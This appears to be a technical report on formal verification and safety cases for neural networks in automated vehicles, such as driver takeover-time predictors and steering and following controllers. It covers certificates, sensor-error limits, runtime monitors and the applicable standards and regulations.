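The paper's counts and probabilities give these results for four simple rules, if the robot can collide only when an object is nearby:

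| Rule | Chance of a collision | Average number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| never wait | 20% | 0 |
| wait if the network predicts a collision course | 2.8% | 0.46 |
| wait unless the network predicts "clear" and the input passes the check | 1.2% | 0.81 |
| wait on every true collision course (perfect predictions) | 0% | 0.25 |

Using the check more than halves the collisions but adds about one wait in every three journeys. Calinescu and colleagues also prove that if requirements can't be met with perfect predictions, no controller with a real network can meet them. Engineers can therefore use the perfect-prediction model to find out early whether their requirements are realistic.

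### Choosing alerts for the driver

Calinescu and colleagues also used DeepDECS to design a controller for driver alerts in a Level 3 car. The network that classifies drivers as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive has the same structure as DeepTake. They trained it on 60% of the data from the Virginia simulator study, used 15% for calibration and validation, and kept 25% for the confusion matrices.

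The controller can use visual, acoustic and haptic alerts in any of eight combinations. With both checks, there are four possible check results for each of the three predicted classes, so the controller needs an alert combination for each of 12 cases. There are therefore 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible controllers. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, tried up to 200,000 of them. The model assigns scores for risk and for nuisance to the driver. Over a 45-minute trip, the expected total could be at most 100 for risk and 6,000 for nuisance.

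Controllers designed as if the network were always right did not meet these limits. Either check led to better controllers, but for this network the confidence check helped much more than the robustness check. Slightly less than half of the test inputs passed the robustness check. Adding this local certificate to the confidence check accounted for most of the computing time and brought only a marginal gain. For the robot, the robustness check worked slightly better than the confidence check.

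### Why the test data matter more than the ball

Calinescu and colleagues prove that an additional check never makes the best available controller worse. This holds even for a useless check, because the search uses only how often predictions were right after each check result. The search would ignore a random check, and if a check were always wrong, the controller could do the opposite of what the check suggests. The proof therefore does not require the ball to match the sensor noise, but it does assume that the test data represent the inputs the car will meet.

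If the car's sensors make errors that are missing from the test data, the probabilities are wrong. In the robot example, if twice as many missed collision courses pass the check on the road as in the test, the collision rate under the most cautious rule rises from 1.2% to 2.3%, although the Markov model still predicts 1.2%. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer and used in snow, and suggest a monitor that detects when conditions have changed.

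A deployer can reduce this problem by adding measured sensor errors to the test recordings before building the confusion matrices. The small number of recordings is harder to overcome. A quarter of the Virginia study's 765 takeover situations is about 190, and the matrices have 36 entries (three true classes, three predictions and four check results), so each entry gets about five situations on average. A deployer should also ask whether any driver's data appears in both the training and test sets.

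Long-lasting errors cause another problem, because the Markov model assumes that predictions are independent of each other given the true class. If crooked glasses make an inattentive driver look attentive for the whole trip, the controller may never issue an alert, but the model assigns such a run of mistakes an extremely low probability.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates a separate error distribution for each environmental condition. For driver monitoring, this could mean separate matrices for daylight, darkness and sunglasses, if the car can detect which condition applies. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to networks that change during use and computes a new controller from the updated network's error rates. Measuring those rates for a takeover network requires new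 data with known takeover times, which ordinary driving rarely provides.

### From a wrong prediction to the car's movement

The harm from a changed label depends on how the car responds to it. Suppose a driver needs 6.1 seconds to take over, but the network predicts less than 2.6. If the car allows only 2.6 seconds, the driver is 3.5 seconds late, and at 60 km/h the car travels another 58 m in that time. The UN rules for automated lane keeping require the car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping, if the driver does not respond. The 2021 attentiveness paper relies on this requirement when it argues that DeepTake is accurate enough. The wrong prediction may then cause a stop in a motorway lane instead of a collision with the hazard, but stopping there is also risky.

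A closed-loop analysis tracks how the network's output changes the car's movement, which in turn changes the next sensor readings the network processes. No published closed-loop proof seems to cover a takeover network, partly because such a proof would need a model of the driver. Researchers have made more progress with networks that steer or brake a car directly.

### Steering between test images

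Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, begin with the steering error that a car can tolerate. Their networks steer a simulated Tesla from camera images at a constant 20 mph. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side of a centred car. A constant steering error Δδ, in radians, moves the car sideways in T seconds by about

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

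where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles, 3.005 m. Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds, based on the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on a simulated highway. The tolerance is then 0.84°.

For many positions along the road, they made one image in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They blended each pair with a single number s:

image(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image), with s between 0 and 1

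The researchers then divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used a verification method called CROWN to bound how far the steering could move for any s. They averaged this change over the lap, allowing a different s at every position, and certified the network if the worst average was within the tolerance. A second road, an urban arterial, had 133 positions. Testing ten strengths at each would require 10¹³³ combinations, while computing the bound takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

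For each road, they trained one network on clear weather only and another on all four conditions, and drove three laps per condition. On the highway, the certificates agreed with the driving in all six cases with a disturbance. The arterial results were less clear:

| Network | Condition | Did the car stay in its lane? | Largest distance from lane centre | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on clear weather | fog, night or low sun | no | above 0.67 m | no |
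| trained on all conditions | fog | yes | 0.59 m | no |
| trained on all conditions | night | yes | 0.30 m | no |
| trained on all conditions | low sun | yes | 0.67 m | yes |

The network with no certificate for night conditions kept the car near the middle of the lane, while the one certified for low sun used all the available room. For fog and night, the average exceeded the tolerance only when the strength changed between positions, which never happened in the test drives.

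The certified low-sun case shows a weakness in the criterion, which covers only the extra steering caused by the disturbance and not the errors that the network already makes in clear weather. Averaging over a lap also lets a long error to the left cancel a long one to the right, although either could take the car out of its lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because judging by the single worst image rejected networks that drove well. Their criterion is a useful predictor, but it does not prove that the car stays in its lane.

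Their most striking result came from the arterial network trained only on clear weather. In fog, its average steering change was 69% of the tolerance at full strength but 101% at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at 0.60. A check of the full-strength images alone would have certified the network in both conditions, yet the car left the lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to the intermediate strengths, but the car drove those laps at full strength, so the intermediate images cannot have caused them. The cause was probably a local error that the average concealed. They have not yet driven laps at the intermediate strengths.

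They also tried a physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned it. A deployer who simulates eye-tracker errors should likewise compare the simulated signals with real ones, and also compare how the network reacts to each.

### A highway controller and its simulator

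Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, start with a proof about the car's movement and derive from it what the network must do. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. In their model, a car follows another in a single lane and may choose a new acceleration only every T seconds. It may hold its speed v for another cycle if

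gap > L + vT + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where the gap is the distance between the same points on the two cars, L is a car's length, u is the front car's speed, b is the weakest braking the following car can count on, and B is the front car's strongest braking. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with L = 5 m, T = 1 s, b = 4 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², the gap must exceed 57.5 m. Prebet and colleagues proved that a car which obeys this rule, and similar ones for braking and accelerating, never hits the car in front, however long the trip.

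They then trained a network in highway-env, a traffic simulator, to choose between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. A verifier called NCubeV, which can handle the squared speeds in the rule, searched for situations in which the network's choice breaks it. After the first network failed, they trained a second one with more emergency braking in the traffic ahead:

| | First network | Second network |
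|---|---|---|
| Regions with counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes reproduced in ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes reproduced with the front car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs with hard braking | 996 | 0 |

The second network's region count comes from a broader check with up to five cars, so it does not show how much the network improved. Comparing its last two results is more informative. The network had no crashes in 1,000 sampled runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the crash rate for starting situations like those sampled. But the verifier searched the whole range of situations and led the researchers to thousands of crashes that those runs had missed.

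The proof can also protect a car whose network fails verification. A monitor checks each action against the rule and replaces a forbidden one with braking. A shield instead picks the permitted action the network rates highest. With either one, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with hard braking. A car with a takeover network could use the same idea to brake in time for a hazard, whatever the network predicts about the driver. But the rule assumes exact positions and speeds, so if the measured gap can be 2 m too long, as in the earlier example of a 100 ms delay, the monitor has to require 2 m more.

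The proof applies only where the model matches the car, and here even the simulator did not match the model. As supplied, the simulator's "brake" action lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and speed up. Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting to apply their rule. The simulated traffic also rarely braked hard, which helps explain why the first network had not learned to respond to hard braking.

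Other differences made the simulated driving look too dangerous. In 221 simulations of the second network's counterexamples, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, although the proof rules out such crashes. The simulator's coarse time steps caused them, and they disappeared with finer steps. In almost all of these cases, however, the network's own choice still led to a crash.

### The racing car and its lidar

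Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Case Study*, applied verification to a real vehicle, a small racing car at the University of Pennsylvania. They trained a dozen networks to turn raw lidar distances directly into steering commands. ttj's forum post, *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, describes the verification problem. The car, a tenth of normal size, drives along a hallway at constant throttle. In the simplest version, the network receives 21 lidar distances. The verifier must prove that the car will not crash for about 7 seconds from any position in a given starting set. Unlike the highway proof, this one covers only a short drive, but it follows the network's actual steering at every step.

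The proof uses a mathematical model of the lidar, which computes each distance from the car's position and the walls. On the real car, faults in the lidar readings made the car behave differently from the verified behaviour. For example, if a laser pulse hits a shiny surface and no echo returns, the lidar may report a very long distance, and the network may steer towards a wall as if it were an opening. A small ball around the correct distances would not contain such a reading. To cover this fault, the model has to include missing echoes, with limits on how many can occur at once and for how long.

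## Stating what a certificate supports in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects the two. For a car with the takeover network, the claim might be that the car always requests a takeover early enough for the driver to respond. A robustness certificate can be part of the evidence, but it only proves something about 25 normalised numbers, which is far from enough on its own to support a claim about a driver on a motorway. The University of York points out that Safe-SCAD's driver-alert system combines a neural network with conventional software. Its safety case therefore needs evidence about both.

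### From the proof to the road

The reasoning needs these premises:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car runs the network that the verifier checked | matching file fingerprints, tests on the car's own computer |
| Sensor errors stay within stated limits | measurements on the road |
| Feature extraction turns these errors into changes inside the certified set | errors injected into raw signals, or a proof that includes the software |
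| No change inside the set alters the label | the certificate |
| The label is right when the sensors make no error | accuracy on drivers with known takeover times |
| The test inputs represent the drivers, roads and weather the car will meet | a sampling plan and recordings that follow it |
| A right label gives the driver enough time | tests or proofs about the whole car |

The verifier supplies only one of the seven. A simple bound shows how much that one contributes. Suppose the network labels the undisturbed input correctly, a certificate covers the sensor limits at that input, and the actual errors stay within those limits. The label in the car is then right. A wrong label is possible only if one of these conditions fails, so

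P(wrong label) ≤ (1 − certified robust accuracy) + P(error outside the limits)

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a certificate. Here, the certificate covers the sensor limits instead of a uniform ball. If certified robust accuracy is 61% and sensor errors exceed the limits in 1% of windows, the upper bound on the misclassification rate is 39% + 1% = 40%. This holds even if sensor errors are largest on the most difficult inputs, because the sum does not require sensor error and input difficulty to be independent.

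The true error rate may be far below 40%, since many inputs without a certificate would keep their label under ordinary noise. But the takeover network is wrong about 14% of the time even without sensor error, so the bound would be about 14% even if the verifier certified every correct prediction and no sensor exceeded its limits. To lower the bound further, a supplier would have to improve the network's accuracy, since a larger radius would not help.

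Some wrong labels are harmless, so a safety case can apply the same formula to the dangerous error alone. For slow drivers, the deployer would calculate the share of test inputs that the network does not label "fast" and that have a targeted certificate against "fast". This share may be much higher than 61%.

### Rewriting "robust to sensor noise"

"The takeover network is robust to sensor noise" does not identify the network, the sensors or the amount of noise. Grese and Pasareanu are more careful about their own method, and write that local guarantees hold only for small regions around individual points. The published figures support a claim like this:

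The proofs cover about 2,500 recorded simulator inputs to the 21-18-11 takeover-time network, with the weights analysed in 2021. For each input, they show that the predicted class stays the same if each of the 25 normalised features changes by no more than a certain distance, even if all of them change together. This distance averages 0.0265 across the inputs, and the smallest is 0.00011. If the features have the same ranges and scaling as in DeepTake, the mean distance corresponds to at most 0.73 mph of error in speed, 25 pixels in horizontal gaze position and 0.09 mm in pupil size. At that distance, the proofs do not cover a 1.0° gaze offset on the monitor, a 100 ms delay in the measured distance to a hazard, or the loss of all eye data. They also do not show that the predicted class is correct.

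This claim omits the share of inputs certified at a useful radius because the published mean, minimum and maximum barely constrain it. Suppose a deployer needs a radius of at least 0.01. The mean would be 0.0265 if about 2.5% of the inputs had the maximum radius of 0.658 and the rest were just below 0.01, but also if nearly every input had a radius close to 0.0265. The share that meets the requirement could therefore be anything from about 2.5% to almost 100%.

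A supplier who had measured the sensors and verified the network over the resulting limits could write something more useful. The numbers in this example are invented:

> Network release 3.2, with the scaling constants from the same release, predicted the correct class for 3,440 of 4,000 windows (86%). The windows come from 80 drivers whose data the developers did not use for training. For 2,440 windows (61%), the prediction was correct and a verifier proved that it stays the same under every combination of these errors: speed up to 0.9 mph too high, steering angle up to 0.05° either way, horizontal gaze up to 66 pixels either way, and the limits listed in the appendix for the other 22 features. In road tests with the same sensors and software, 1% of windows had larger errors. The claim excludes drivers in sunglasses and windows with more than 0.2 seconds of missing eye data. In those cases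 the car ignores the prediction and requests the takeover as early as it can.

An assessor can check each of the numbers and calculate the 40% bound from them. The bound applies only outside the excluded cases, so the supplier also has to report how often those cases occur.

The margin of error on the 61% depends more on the number of drivers than on the number of windows, because windows from one driver resemble each other. If the certified share varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error with 80 drivers is about 20/√80, or 2.2 points, compared with 0.8 points if the 4,000 windows were independent. With the 17 drivers of the Virginia study, it would be 4.9 points.

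### False confidence and partial evidence

Cullen and colleagues, at the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They warn of a false sense of security, and non-technical readers may also overestimate a certificate if nobody explains its limits.

A certified label can be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class, with the same confidence, for every input. Every input gets a certificate, but the classifier is useless. A takeover network that always predicted "medium" would likewise have an unlimited certified radius. A certificate also cannot show whether someone has tampered with an input, since the altered input may have a certificate of its own. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only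 reliable information to act on. The DeepDECS results for driver alerts suggest that even this may be of little use, since adding a robustness check to a confidence check brought only a marginal gain.

The opposing view, that even a partial improvement helps, is stronger for sensor errors than for attacks. An attacker who learns a certificate's limits can choose a change just outside them, so it means little that 99% of ordinary errors fall inside. Errors from a worn tyre are not chosen to evade the certificate, so if 99% of windows on the road stay within the limits, the certificate is relevant to 99% of windows. It also covers the worst combination of these errors, which random tests would probably miss.

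Readers can still misunderstand a certificate. Cullen and colleagues recommend presenting certificates as limited assurances, tied to particular threats, perturbation bounds and data. A claim that lists its physical limits and exclusions follows this recommendation. They also advise restricting access to certificates, because an attacker can use them to search for harmful inputs more efficiently. A supplier can give the assessor the full results in confidence and publish only the claim.

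### Changes that void a certificate

Some changes to the car mean that the proof no longer describes its network. Others leave the proof true but break the reasoning around it:

| Change | What no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, even on the same data | every proof about the old weights | verification and accuracy tests |
| Compression or a different numerical precision | the match between the verified network and the running one | verification, tests on the car's computer |
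| Refitted scaling constants | the physical limits and the position of every certified input | conversion, verification and accuracy tests |
| New sensor, mounting position or sensor firmware | the measured error limits | sensor measurements and error injection, then verification if the limits grow or the inputs shift |
| New filter, gap filler or window length | the link between sensor errors and features | feature extraction for every test input, error injection, verification and accuracy tests |
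| New decision rule, such as acting only above 90% probability | the relevance of the proved property | verification of a new property |
| New drivers, roads or weather | the coverage of the test inputs | recordings, accuracy tests and verification |

Refitted scaling is easy to overlook because the network file stays the same. Suppose new training drives raise the standard deviation of speed from 10 to 12 mph, and the developers update that constant but keep the old network. In the toy classifier, the normalised features of the driver with 4.0 mm pupils at 45 mph change from (1.0, 0.5) to (1.0, 0.42). The certified ball around the old point has a radius of 0.033, so it does not contain the new one. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file, and a supplier could also store one for the scaling constants and the feature-extraction software.

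Retraining a network can greatly change the share of images certified while its accuracy stays almost the same. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* tested ten copies of a small image network, trained on handwritten digits with different random seeds until each reached 99.4% accuracy. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to five minutes for each of 100 test images. With a permitted change of 0.007 per pixel, it certified 54.3% of the images on average across the copies. The standard deviation between copies was 28.9 percentage points for the certified share but only 0.057 points for accuracy. For images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the permitted change.

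The 28.9-point difference between two copies may reflect a difference of only about 0.001 in their typical radius, which is 14% of 0.007. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a permitted change of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. Retraining may hardly affect the certified share if the sensor limits are well inside most certified radii, but the share could fall sharply if the limits are close to the typical radius. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a takeover network, so a supplier cannot assume that the old share still applies after retraining.

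The researchers object to keeping the most robust of many copies because this amounts to tuning the network on its test data. When they split their 100 images into halves, the copies' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 96.6% for digits but as low as 31.1% for Mars frost. Chance may explain part of the weak correlation, since each half had only 50 images.

### What standards and laws require

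Several of the main standards and regulations require evidence to which a certificate could contribute, but none seems to prescribe a perturbation set for a takeover network or to require that a certificate's limits match measured sensor errors.

The most specific standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, on formal methods for neural networks. Its first edition, published in August 2023, is still current. To prove that a network performs well with noisy inputs, a user must state a stability property and define the domain where it should hold through clear attributes, which should have limits. The user chooses those attributes and limits. Under the standard, a stability criterion applies to a whole domain and not just to a set of examples, such as the validation data, so the 2,500 local takeover certificates do not meet a stability criterion for driving in general.

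Under the same standard, a comparison of two networks is accurate only if both perform the same task and the criterion has the same domain and objective for each. A supplier who compares two uniform radii based on different scaling constants does not meet this condition.

ISO/IEC note that global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, are easier to define when the features have a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. Many takeover features also have a meaning. For example, an assessor could ask for a proof that the network never predicts the fastest class for a driver who has not looked at the road for ten seconds, whatever values the other features take within their ranges. Unlike a local certificate, this proof would also apply to new drivers.

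Two ISO documents cover road vehicles more broadly. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a function is not good enough, such as when low sun blinds a camera. The measured sensor errors and the excluded conditions belong in the analysis of these hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends vehicle safety work to AI and includes guidance on building the safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than an international standard.

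The UN rules regulate the behaviour of the whole car. Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to monitor whether the driver is available. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The authorities test the car and audit the manufacturer's safety concept, and a certificate could be included in the audit documents. Regulation No 171, on driver control assistance, covers systems in which the driver remains responsible throughout. It requires monitoring of the driver's attention, but a takeover-time prediction matters less there.

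The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) sets the general safety requirements for new vehicles. It provides for drowsiness and distraction warnings, and for driver availability monitoring in automated vehicles, which assesses whether the driver is in a position to take over. This monitoring is the closest legal category to the takeover network. The distraction rules specify how soon the system must warn a driver who looks away, but not how much error the eye tracker may have.

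Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. It gives no perturbation set or numerical threshold. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

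For cars, however, Article 15 will not apply directly even in 2028. The Act lists vehicle type approval among the product laws in Section B of Annex I, to which only a few of its articles apply, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, according to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts detailed rules for AI safety components in automated vehicles. This obliges the Commission to consider robustness but does not oblige a manufacturer to produce a certificate.

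A supplier cannot avoid the term "safety component" just by selling the takeover predictor as a comfort feature. Under the definition the European Union adopted in 2026, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A predictor that can cause the car to issue its takeover request too late would meet the second condition.

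### Questions for an assessor

Since the rules leave the perturbation set to the supplier, the assessor has to judge whether it is suitable. These questions cover the points at which a takeover certificate is most likely to fail:

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| Is the verified network file the one in the car? | "It has the same architecture, but we have retrained it since." |
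| What are the limits in physical units? | "The radius is 0.03 in normalised units." |
| Where do the limits come from? | "They are the largest values for which the proof succeeded." |
| How do errors in the raw signals change the features? | "We added noise to the feature vector." |
| Does the proof cover errors in all features at once? | "We tested each feature separately." |
| What share of test inputs has a correct and certified label? | "The mean radius is 0.0265." |
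| How did you count runs that reached the time limit? | "We left them out." |
| Which drivers and conditions do the test inputs represent? | "Young drivers in a simulator", for a car sold to the public |
| How many copies did you train, and how did you choose this one? | "We kept the copy with the most certificates on these test inputs." |
| Which errors fall outside the limits, and how does the car respond to them? | "There are none." |
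| Which changes require a new proof? | "Only changes to the network." |

Any of these answers should stop the assessor from accepting the certificate as evidence about sensor errors. The car may still be safe for other reasons. If it always requests the takeover early enough for very slow drivers, and can stop safely when nobody responds, its safety case may not need the prediction. The manufacturer would then have to show that drivers do not start ignoring the early requests.
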